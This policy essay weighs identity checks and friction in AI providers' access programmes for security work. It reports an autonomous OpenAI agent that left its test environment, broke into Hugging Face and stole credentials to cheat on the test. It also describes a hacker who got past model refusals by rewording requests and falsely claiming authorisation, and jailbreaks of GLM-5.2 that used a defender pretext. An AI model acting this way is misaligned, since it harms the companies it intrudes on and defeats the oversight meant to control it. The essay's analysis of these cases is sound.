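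Requiring people to apply directed the money to poorer households. Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than those in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. Slightly fewer households became beneficiaries in the application villages (73 of the 2,000 surveyed) than where officials made home visits (86 of 1,998), so the improvement didn't come from expanding the programme. The researchers estimated that, for the same budget, the application system would reduce the poverty gap (a measure of how far the poor fall below the poverty line) by 29 to 41% more.

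Part of the improvement probably came from poor families whom the officials' list had missed. But the applicants who passed were also poorer than the families who would have passed if officials had tested everyone. Among households that looked equally poor on the asset test, those that applied tended to consume less, so the decision to apply was a sign of poverty that the test couldn't detect. If misusers behave in a similar way, requiring an application might keep out some whom an AI provider's reviewers would have failed to recognise.

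Alatas and colleagues explained the effect with a model of the choice to apply. Leaving aside individual quirks, a household applies if

p × B > C

where p is its chance of passing, B is the value of the payments, allowing for the fact that they come later, and C is the cost of applying. A very poor household with a 40% chance can expect $52 a year. A household with the median level of consumption has a 3.6% chance and can expect less than $5 a year, and its trip usually costs more because its time is worth more. The estimated model attributed most of the sorting to better-off families who expected to fail and didn't bother. They had some idea of their chances because local facilitators had held meetings to explain whom the programme was for and what sort of questions to expect.

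Within the application villages, the researchers randomly placed some registration sites farther away. Fewer people applied, but in a 2013 draft of the paper Alatas and colleagues reported that the extra distance put off rich and poor "in roughly equal proportions". Requiring both husband and wife to attend made little difference, because anyone who couldn't bring a spouse could easily get a letter of exemption.

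For an AI provider, the Indonesian results suggest that requiring modest effort from applicants works well alongside a reasonably accurate review, and that a longer form will mostly drive away legitimate applicants and misusers alike. A misuser who expects a reviewer to phone the employer listed on the form has little reason to invent one. But the incentive to stay away depends on the payoff, B, as well as the chance of success, p. The Indonesian families who stayed at home gave up a small chance of a small payment, whereas a gang that expects $100,000 from an attack would gain $1,000 on average from an application with a 1% chance of success, and it can submit several under different names.

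The application requirement also excluded many of the people the programme was meant to help, since only about 60% of the very poor applied. The 2013 draft lists several possible reasons why small obstacles put off the wrong people, including stigma, lack of self-control and poor information. In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues noted that the rich lose more money for each hour spent applying, but the poor may lose more well-being.

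When the US Social Security Administration closed local offices where people could get help applying for disability benefits, the added burden disproportionately deterred people who qualified. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs later. Applications in the affected areas fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. If 50 out of every 100 applicants normally qualified, a closure would mean ten fewer applications and eight fewer successful ones. The effects were largest for people with moderately severe conditions and for people with little education.

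The closures show that a burden can fall hardest on people who qualify but struggle with paperwork, although they were not a random experiment and nobody intended them as a screening device. Deshpande and Li found that crowding at the remaining offices seemed to matter more than longer journeys or the loss of information. In Indonesia, by contrast, the government staffed the registration sites and brought in facilitators to explain the process. The American results may therefore be a better guide to an AI programme with a long queue and little help for applicants. In such a programme, a large company can assign the forms to its compliance staff, while an independent researcher has to work them out alone.

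Neither study can show whether a similar obstacle would reduce harm from AI. A better-off Indonesian family that didn't apply went without the money, but a misuser who abandons an AI provider's application form may get similar help elsewhere.

### How much harm filtering prevents

A simple calculation shows what the benefit of friction depends on. The formula and all the values are illustrative, and come from none of the works above. Suppose that a provider has been offering a model openly and now adds a check. Let 1 be the harm that a typical misuser could do with that model if nothing stopped them. Four other quantities matter:

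- d is the share of misusers who leave because of the friction.
- g is the share of misuse that the service would have stopped anyway, for example through refusals, classifiers and account bans.
- s is the share of those leavers who switch to an unguarded alternative.
- h is the harm that the alternative allows, on the same scale.

Before the provider adds the check, each misuser does an average harm of 1 − g. Afterwards, the people who stay still do that much harm, and the people who switch do h. The harm that friction prevents, per misuser, is therefore

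d × [(1 − g) − s × h]

The part in square brackets compares the harm a leaver would have done on the guarded service with the harm the average leaver does after leaving. Suppose d = 0.6 and g = 0.5, so that friction drives away 60% of misusers and the service was already stopping half of all misuse. If half of the leavers switch, and the alternative allows 40% as much harm, then s × h is 0.2 and friction prevents 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.18. Average harm falls from 0.5 to 0.32. But if 80% of leavers switch and the alternative allows 80% as much harm, s × h is 0.64 and the result is 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.64) = −0.084. Friction then increases harm, because it moves people from a service that stopped half of their attempts to one that stops none.

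Supporters of access controls also emphasise that a provider can monitor identified customers more effectively. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists a user's background and earlier conversations as information that could help a detector recognise misuse. A reviewer can also compare what customers do with what they said they would do. The paper borrows warning signs from banking, such as a sudden jump in activity or a change in who owns an account. If the provider bans a misuser, that person needs another identity, rather than just another email address, to open a new account.

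Let g′ be the share of misuse that the service stops once it knows who its customers are. The extra benefit comes from the misusers who stay, and equals

(1 − d) × (g′ − g)

If g′ is 0.7, this adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The table gives the results for both levels of displacement.

| | Less displacement | More displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of leavers who switch (s) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Harm the alternative allows (h) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
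| Average harm before friction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average harm after friction | 0.32 | 0.584 |
| Harm prevented by driving misusers away | +0.18 | −0.084 |
| Extra harm prevented by identifying those who stay | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Total harm prevented | +0.26 | −0.004 |

When more misusers go elsewhere, better monitoring almost exactly cancels the damage. A provider would then gain more from a check that identifies misusers without scaring them off than from one that drives them away.

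Whether driving misusers away helps or hurts depends on whether s × h is smaller than 1 − g. The share who leave determines only how large the effect is. A provider therefore can't judge its friction only by counting the suspicious applicants who gave up. It also needs to know where they went and what they could do there.

Driving misusers away becomes less useful as a service's other safeguards improve. If the service already stopped 90% of misuse, the same friction would do slight harm even with less displacement (0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.06), because more misuse would have been stopped if the misusers had stayed.

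The formula also assumes that all misusers would do equal harm. People who leave when they see an identity check are probably less determined than those who stay, and many of them might never have done much harm. If the 60% who leave account for only 10% of the potential harm, d should be 0.1, and the benefit in the lower-displacement case falls from 0.18 to 0.03. The calculation also leaves out any burden on legitimate users, so a small positive result wouldn't be enough to justify the friction.

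Unlike the provider in this example, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use verification in their cyber programmes to unlock extra help. Someone who won't verify gets the same refusals as before, so the check drives few people away, and the main danger comes from misusers who pass. Suppose the service stops 90% of misuse on ordinary accounts but only 30% on verified ones, because verified customers face fewer refusals. Each misuser who passes then adds 0.6 to the expected harm. If one misuser in fifty passes, the average increase is 0.012 per misuser, and the programme is worthwhile only if the extra help to defenders outweighs this added harm.

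## The case that friction sends users to unguarded models

Customers who won't verify their identity still get refusals, and a refusal can drive people away even when the identity check doesn't. Critics of access restrictions think many of those who leave get the same help from an open-weight model. If the critics are right, a provider that tightens its rules loses customers and prevents little harm.

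### The displacement argument

Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, made the argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), two weeks after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models. He called the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He pointed to an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, which found that it was competitive with American models released about two months earlier on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

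Uren argues that open-weight models already help experts work faster, that routine hacking no longer needs the best models, and that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. He doesn't claim that anyone can get such a model to carry out a whole attack. He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desk at home. He therefore thinks governments should put less effort into mandatory guardrails and export bans and more into securing computer systems.

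Uren's argument depends on what misusers do when they are blocked, but most accounts of switching models come from defenders. The best known is from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, it got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's dataset processing to run code on one of its machines. Over a weekend the agent took deeper control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and moved into several internal computer clusters. It reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with its public models and datasets.

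The company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agent had done. The team wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

The team first tried leading commercial models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. The analysis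 took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would normally have expected.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Clément Delangue, its chief executive, went further. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He said that defenders need AI agents because attackers already use them and ignore guardrails, and that open models are the fastest way to give everyone these capabilities. Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument because his business is built around open models, and he opposed restrictions on them before the attack. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, was concerned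 about competition with China and saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do not refuse.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know that the models that had attacked it were OpenAI's. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes a statement that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had reduced their refusals for that purpose. OpenAI explained that the models gained internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

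Delangue was therefore right that no guardrails constrained this attacker, but that was because its developer had relaxed them. The case did not involve a misuser who moved to an open-weight model after an identity check turned them away. It is evidence about how safeguards affect defenders and has little to do with where blocked attackers go.

Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* treats the attack as a sign that access limits can't hold, because many other models could have done the same. It cites the Czech company Aisle, which reproduced Mythos's results in finding software flaws with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). A blocked user with enough skill might make up for a weaker model in the same way. This argument is serious for experts but much weaker for unskilled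 misusers, who would have to build the harness or find someone else's.

### Whether verified access could have come in time

Automatic safeguards blocked Hugging Face's logs, and its disclosure doesn't mention that it applied for verified access. A provider that already knew the account belonged to Hugging Face's security team could have let the logs through, so the case supports verification at least as well as it supports open models.

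OpenAI did something like this afterwards, announcing on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, a Reuters report by Soni and Singh, quotes the announcement. It also quotes Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, who thought that American developers should replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", which is more or less tiered access.

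But OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face had published its findings. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the two companies realised only on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident. The access could help Hugging Face strengthen its defences, but it came too late for the first analysis of the logs.

Current review times would cause the same problem. A company that applies after discovering an intruder will probably have to do its most urgent work without the model. At Hugging Face, even the two-day review that Anthropic aims for with Defense Access would have used up most of the time that AI saved.

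A review that takes days can still help a company respond to an attack within hours if the company completes it beforehand. The approval must then work at short notice, so the people who will respond must already have access and their login devices. It must also cover the model they will use. Until October, Anthropic's verification programme covered Opus and Sonnet but not Fable, so advance approval could have helped Hugging Face with only one of the two models reported to have blocked it.

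Many companies won't apply in advance, particularly small ones that have never suffered a serious attack. They could hire a forensic firm that already has access. A provider could also give an applicant temporary access immediately and do the full review later, but misusers can claim to be under attack too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that some hackers got past GLM-5.2's restrictions by telling it they wanted to protect their company from attacks. Temporary access would be safer if it covered only the analysis of logs and existing malware, which probably helps an attacker less than new exploit code does.

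Hugging Face would still have had a reason to use GLM-5.2 if verification had been faster. It ran the model itself, which kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, on its own systems. Anthropic by default requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data. Some companies would choose a local model for such work even if hosted models never refused them, so friction doesn't explain their choice.

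### Other defenders who switched

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who co-founded Coursera, had a similar experience with a more ordinary task. His team wanted a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he released with a colleague. They tried Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Ng (2026) wrote in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that both refused. Codex mapped out possible attacks competently but then wouldn't continue, while Claude Code tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, running inside OpenWorker.

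Ng could think of no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But a provider can't easily tell whether the code belongs to the user. OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker could download the same files and ask for the same review. A provider could resolve this by asking for proof that Ng's team maintains the project. Ng doesn't mention trying to get verified access, and like Delangue, he has a stake in the answer because he recommends his own open tool.

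Ng also said that a number of security officers had told him they were frustrated with refusals by the leading closed models. He didn't say how many, and they may not have switched providers. When Fable declines a request, the user can accept the older model that Anthropic offers instead and stay with the same provider.

Security organisations have started to advise defenders to prepare for AI models to refuse their requests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* tells incident responders to plan their tools with the expectation that a hosted model may block them. Talos, the security research group at the networking company Cisco, calls the burden of such blocks a "safety penalty" and recommends that organisations track how often their models refuse.

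Preparation of this kind could make displacement last. Suppose that a guarded model is worth 60 units to a security team and that friction costs it 20, which leaves 40. An open-weight model would be worth 50, but setting it up costs 30, which leaves 20, so the team stays with the guarded model. Then an emergency forces it to set up the open-weight model anyway. The setup cost is now in the past, the alternative is worth the full 50, and the team has a reason to use it for its next job too. The provider would have to cut the friction from 20 units to less than 10 to win the team back. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever setup is a large part of the cost of switching.)

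Total usage figures can't show how common this is, because they don't separate a security tester who switched models after a refusal from a programmer who switched to save money. Soni and Singh report that GLM-5.2 climbed quickly in the usage rankings of developer platforms such as OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many companies. But the model was also new, nearly as capable as its American rivals at coding, and cheaper, with a running cost that Axios put at roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

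Two kinds of data could distinguish the effect of price from the effect of refusals. The first is a record of what individual customers did in the hours after a refusal. The second is a comparison of security work with tasks that the safeguards don't affect, such as building a website. Price should draw customers away for both kinds of work, whereas refusals should mainly affect security work. Organisations that follow Cisco's advice and also record which model their staff used next will have the first kind of data for those staff.

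### The June 2026 restriction on foreign nationals

GLM-5.2 came out within days of the most drastic restriction so far on American models. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

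Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This implies that withdrawing one model achieves little while others offer the same capability. Anthropic made this displacement argument even though it restricts access itself.

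Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). An NVIDIA model page (2026) gives the same date for the weights. The American restrictions ended on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The next day, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

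*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, mentions the one-day gap between the order and GLM-5.2's launch and suggests that American restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. That may well be true, but the timing alone doesn't show that the order drove users to GLM-5.2. Z.ai can't have trained a 753-billion-parameter model in a day, and it had already released GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, so a successor was no surprise. The dates also don't show how many of GLM-5.2's users had lost access to Fable, or how many would have tried GLM-5.2 anyway.

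If Anthropic had responded to the order by shutting out only foreign nationals, researchers could have tested whether those users took up GLM-5.2 faster than Americans did. But it disabled the models for everyone, which left no comparison group. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a customer who lost Fable could also have moved to Opus.

The June order was a ban, not friction, because no customer could get access by proving anything. But it gave developers a reason to add identity checks, since a company has to know its customers' nationality to exclude only foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

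### What a provider loses when a user leaves

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a hosted model can see who uses it and for what. When someone moves to an open-weight model, the developer can no longer see what they do, so it can't connect several suspicious requests, warn the user or a likely victim, or close the account. Travis Lanham, chief technology officer of the security company Armadin, told Axios that an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 locally operates with "zero visibility to any provider or defender".

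The developer also learns less about how people attack its safeguards. Anthropic supplemented Fable's safeguards with monitoring to catch successful jailbreaks quickly, and kept customers' data for 30 days to study how the jailbreaks worked. Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule had real drawbacks with customers. If the rule drove some of them to other models, Anthropic could no longer study what they did.

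Some oversight can remain after a user switches to an unguarded model. The files for GLM-5.2 take up about 1.5 terabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can run, so many people use the model through a hosting company. That company could keep records and close accounts, although the original provider wouldn't see any of this.

How much protection is lost when a user switches to an open-weight model also depends on how well the provider was monitoring them. Uren describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively, repeated that he had permission for the work, and got what he wanted. The details come from the security firm OALABS, which obtained a copy of his working files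 from a hacked machine he was using. If he had switched to an open-weight model, the providers would have lost the ability to monitor him, but they were barely stopping him as it was.

In the harm calculation, such weak monitoring means a low g, the share of misuse that the service stops anyway, so the hacker's departure would have added little harm. The weak monitoring is also an argument for verification. The hacker got the models to help by claiming to be an authorised tester, but a reviewer who asked for a contract or a client's phone number might have exposed the claim as false.

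### Whether misusers switch too

Uren's hacker fits the displacement argument poorly because he stayed with hosted models. Uren thinks the hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, a model that people can run on their own computers. That may be true, but he had little reason to switch while a false story got him help from hosted models. He often gave Claude vague instructions and left it to find the weaknesses and write the exploit code. Someone who relies on a model that heavily has more to lose than an expert does by switching to a weaker one.

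The defenders' switch is weak evidence about what people like him would do. Hugging Face had the engineers and hardware to run a very large model, and Ng's team had built the software it switched to. An organised criminal group may have similar resources, but a lone beginner probably doesn't. Defenders can also discuss their choice of model in public, while misusers have good reason to hide theirs.

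Honest users may meet more refusals than dishonest ones. Hugging Face submitted real attack code and was refused, while the hacker chose wording that the safeguards would accept. If this is typical, the people who leave after a refusal will include many defenders and relatively few skilled liars. The refusals would still make defence slower and more expensive, but they wouldn't move much misuse to open-weight models. An identity check might change the mix of people who leave, because convincing documents are harder to fake than a story.

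Some direct evidence suggests that criminals are interested in open-weight models. Jason Baker, a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint, told Axios that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Roye Bass, an analyst at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, said that criminals could use it to build tools they previously had to buy from one another, such as malicious chatbots and stolen API keys. Those buyers had already found ways around the official services before GLM-5.2 appeared. Switching from a stolen key to a free model saves them money, but a new identity check didn't cause the switch.

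Baker also cautioned that much of the AI-written malware seen so far isn't very good, and that few criminals have the skill to use AI on the scale they would like. So not every blocked misuser can yet use a capable model, even one that anyone can download.

The alternatives can also become more restricted. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to partners for two weeks, and during that time a misuser who wanted the company's newest model would have faced vetting there too, though GLM-5.2 was still free to download.

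## The case that friction burdens the wrong people and gives developers too much power

Even if nobody switched to an open-weight model, friction would still take time, money and privacy from users, nearly all of whom are honest. Critics object that it burdens people who were never dangerous and lets a few companies decide who gets the best tools.

### How people treat burdensome safeguards

For two decades after Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, researchers rarely studied how easy passwords were to use. In 1999 Adams and Sasse did, using 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews at two companies. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down, and one employee blamed having to change them every month. Others numbered the same word (name1, name2, name3). Adams and Sasse concluded that most of these people took security seriously when they could see the reason for a rule. They worked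 around rules because the rules got in the way of their jobs, not because they were careless, and then thought less of the other rules too.

One of the companies required individual passwords for group work, partly so that it could trace who had done what. Few users had considered that they might be traced. The one who had was using other people's passwords for certain transactions, so that those people would be blamed if something went wrong.

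A verified AI account has the same weakness. Suppose a security company has 100 testers, but Anthropic's limit for Red Team Access is 75 approved users. The approved testers may well run requests for the other 25, and the provider's records will then list the wrong people.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their decisions depended largely on the drawbacks and benefits they had experienced or expected. The paper describes a threshold beyond which compliance wanes, so an employer should use this limited "budget" for the rules that matter most. *Comply or die is dead*, a later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, found that employees' reasons for breaking the rules stemmed from a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

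A budget of this kind is easy to exhaust when several organisations draw on it. A tester who uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI proves her identity twice, registers a hardware key with one company and replaces her API keys every week for the other, on top of following her employer's rules. Each company sees only its own requirements, so nobody tracks the total burden.

### When ignoring security advice is rational

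Adams and Sasse thought security departments should explain the threats to users better. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users often understood the trade-off better than the experts did. He didn't dispute that most security advice does some good, but he objected that the people giving it treated users' time as if it had no value.

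He starts with an imaginary attack that affects 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to deal with. Averaged over all users, that is a tenth of an hour each per year, or just under one second a day. Any advice that takes each user longer than that per day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it prevents every case.

His figures for phishing, in which a fake website steals a password, are just as lopsided. He put direct American losses at $60 million a year. That was 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online, or less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage. If each of them spent one minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

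In general, Herley thought that advice does more good than harm only if

cost of following it < Δp × H

where Δp is the reduction in a user's chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. Security experts tend to talk about H alone, the worst case. For phishing, which caught about 0.37% of users a year, the worst case is some 270 times the average loss.

The same test works for access to an AI model if the provider adds up the costs and benefits for everyone. To use invented figures, suppose that 100,000 applicants a year each spend three hours on a check, and that their time is worth $50 an hour. The check costs $15 million a year. It breaks even if it reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.15 percentage points, or if it prevents 150 break-ins a year that would cost $100,000 each. Friction is therefore much easier to justify for pathogen design than for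 routine hacking, if the catastrophe is a real possibility and the check helps prevent it.

Herley's conclusion about users applies less well to AI models. People who follow password advice are usually protecting themselves, so widespread refusal is some evidence that the advice isn't worth following. But the check on an applicant for an AI model protects strangers, so an applicant who gives up on the form may be acting rationally even if the check is well worth having.

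In cybersecurity, however, friction affects more than the applicants, because their work protects other people too. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, warns that if defenders don't make full use of AI, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. If a three-hour form delays the repair of a hospital's network by a week, the delay does more harm than the loss of the applicant's three hours.

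### Friction that users accept

Some usability researchers defend friction. *The Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction* (Distler, Lenzini and colleagues, 2020) defines useful friction as the kind that makes risky behaviour less common while keeping the overall experience good enough that people don't abandon the service. Its example is a speed bump, which still lets drivers go fast but makes slowing down more comfortable. The bump in the paper's photograph has a gap at the side for bicycles.

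Tiered access spares most customers the stricter checks, much as a gap in a speed bump lets bicycles through. But a bicycle fits through because it is narrow, whereas an AI provider has to work out who deserves to skip the checks, and that requires paperwork.

Distler and colleagues also describe experiments with warnings that keep changing form so that users can't click through them out of habit. Users took fewer unjustified risks with these than with ordinary warnings. Another version told users that auditors would see their answers and could suspend them for unjustified ones. This improved security even more, but users didn't find it acceptable. AI providers who monitor verified customers should probably expect a similar reaction.

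Distler and colleagues advise against slowing down people who are short of time, which would include a team responding to a break-in. They also admit that their examples of good friction still need testing. Most of those examples protect users from their own mistakes, so users who understand the delay have some reason to accept it. But someone who uploads a passport to protect strangers gets little in return unless passing the check gives them access to something.

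Anthropic and OpenAI can defend their cyber programmes against the complaint about burden with Wybitul's argument that an optional check leaves nobody worse off than a refusal. The argument is sound as long as the refusals stay the same. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Dianne Penn, a product manager, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that the safeguards might send some legitimate security work to an older model. A provider has less reason to relax safeguards like these if it can point honest customers to a verification page. If it tightens them instead, customers will need the check for work they used to do without it.

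### What vetting cost pathogen research

The United States began vetting legitimate experts on a large scale after the attacks of September 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 restricted who could work with select agents, the germs and toxins that the government considers potential weapons, and required exhaustive records of how laboratories transported, guarded and used them. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the rules were forecast to cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year.

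Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked in the scientific literature for signs that the two laws had harmed research. They compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, counting papers, authors and newcomers to the field, and mapping which institutions published together. They used research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, another bacterium, as a control.

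The field and its networks of collaborating institutions grew after 2002. Dias and colleagues had expected the work to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, but it didn't. They did find two bad signs. Authors joined and left the field at a higher rate than before, which didn't happen with *Klebsiella*, and grant money per published paper rose two- to fivefold.

*Biosecurity laws hobble research*, by Grant, reports anthrax figures from Elizabeth Casman, who led the study. Before 2002, $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 papers, and afterwards it produced 3, so the cost per paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. For Ebola, the cost per paper roughly doubled.

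The laws probably don't account for the whole increase. The Bush administration was putting more money into this research at the same time, as Graber notes in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*. A field that suddenly gets much more money may well publish fewer papers per dollar under any rules, because new laboratories take years to produce results. Counting papers also doesn't measure their quality or show whether the laws prevented an attack.

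The interviews do suggest that part of the increase came from the rules. Some researchers told Casman that the paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that money for experiments went on guards, cameras and walls. Laboratories had to record precise volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same building. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that clearance for the highest-security laboratory had taken her about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory where they trained for the highest-security one.

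The evidence on foreign collaboration is mixed. Casman said that the laws had inhibited it, and Hensley had waited nine months for a virus sample from Germany. But in the study itself, joint papers by American and foreign authors became more common in Ebola research. They declined only in anthrax research that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, which is where one would expect security rules to matter least.

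Vetting also made honest scientists nervous. *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (2009) reports that biodefence researchers in a nationwide survey were very anxious about breaking the rules by accident. *Pathogen Security* summarises Casadevall and Relman's suggestion that the policies might hold back work on countermeasures and so leave society more vulnerable to the diseases the laws were meant to guard against.

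An AI provider's identity check is far lighter than these laws, so the fivefold figure doesn't predict the effect on virologists who use AI. The scientists' complaints are more useful as a guide to which requirements are most burdensome. The initial clearance was slow, but much of what they complained about was paperwork that continued for as long as they did the research. The equivalents in an AI programme are weekly key changes, separate approvals for each service and explanations of blocked requests, which deserve at least as much attention as the application form.

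### Who gets left out

The Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0* explains that the pathogen laws kept "restricted persons" away from select agents. These categories included some foreigners from designated countries and US citizens with criminal records. AI providers rarely name such categories, but every document they ask for excludes people who don't have it.

A refugee may have no passport, and a teenager who finds real flaws in software is too young for OpenAI's programme. Freelancers can't get access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's tiers for exploit development, however good their record, apart from a few existing exceptions at OpenAI. Nationality also matters, though less openly. OpenAI doesn't offer its programme everywhere, and Anthropic reviews applications for its top tier with the US government. A foreign electricity company may not want to describe its weak points to that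 government. The price of a paid plan is trivial for a company, but perhaps not for a student in a poor country.

Requiring data retention excludes organisations that have promised their own clients confidentiality. In April 2026 OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be fully available with zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of what customers send. It was particularly concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, because it knows less about who they are and what they want. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* called this the "catch" in the programme.

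Some of the defenders who most need help are also poorly equipped to apply for it. CSIS says open-source software projects, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities are particularly vulnerable, and wants Congress to fund their defences. A volunteer who maintains software that a large bank depends on has to fill in the application forms in their spare time.

Providers can help these groups without making each of them apply. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes a plan to extend trusted access to state and local governments and smaller infrastructure providers. OpenAI also runs a $10 million grant programme for cybersecurity, and by April its free security scans had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. A volunteer whose project gets a scan benefits from the model without proving anything. But OpenAI decides which projects to help,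 so this help does not address the complaint that companies have too much power.

### Privacy

According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's identity check for individuals used a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processed. If an ID leaks, its owner can't change their date of birth, or easily change their face, the way they could change a stolen password. Each additional provider that runs its own check adds another place from which these documents could leak.

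The records of what people do with the model may be even more sensitive. A penetration tester's conversations can reveal unrepaired flaws in a client's network and include working instructions for exploiting them. If a provider stores such conversations from thousands of testers, a state intelligence service would very much like to steal them. The hardware keys that protect each tester's account don't protect the provider's archive.

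Identity checks also deter some people who have done nothing wrong, because the checks give investigators a record of honest users too. A researcher who studies spyware that her own government uses, for example, may have good reason not to attach her name to the work.

Developers could reduce these burdens without dropping the checks. A verification company could check a customer's documents and tell the developer only whether the customer passed. It would keep a record linking the customer's name to the account, which a court could request. The developer would lose some of its ability to judge customers by their background, but a banned customer would still need a new identity to return.

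### Companies as gatekeepers

For decades, a security company's advantage came mainly from its talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argued in June 2026 that access to AI models had become another advantage, making Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" in the industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the company had just expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets a developer keep its most dangerous capabilities away from most people and still sell them, while it considers a stock market listing.

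Lobbying favours whoever already knows the right people. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether an organisation got access because its systems are important or because it is a valuable customer. OpenAI also sells its own security product, Codex Security, so it may be deciding whether competitors get access. None of this shows that either company has favoured anyone improperly, but applicants who suspect favouritism have no easy way to find out.

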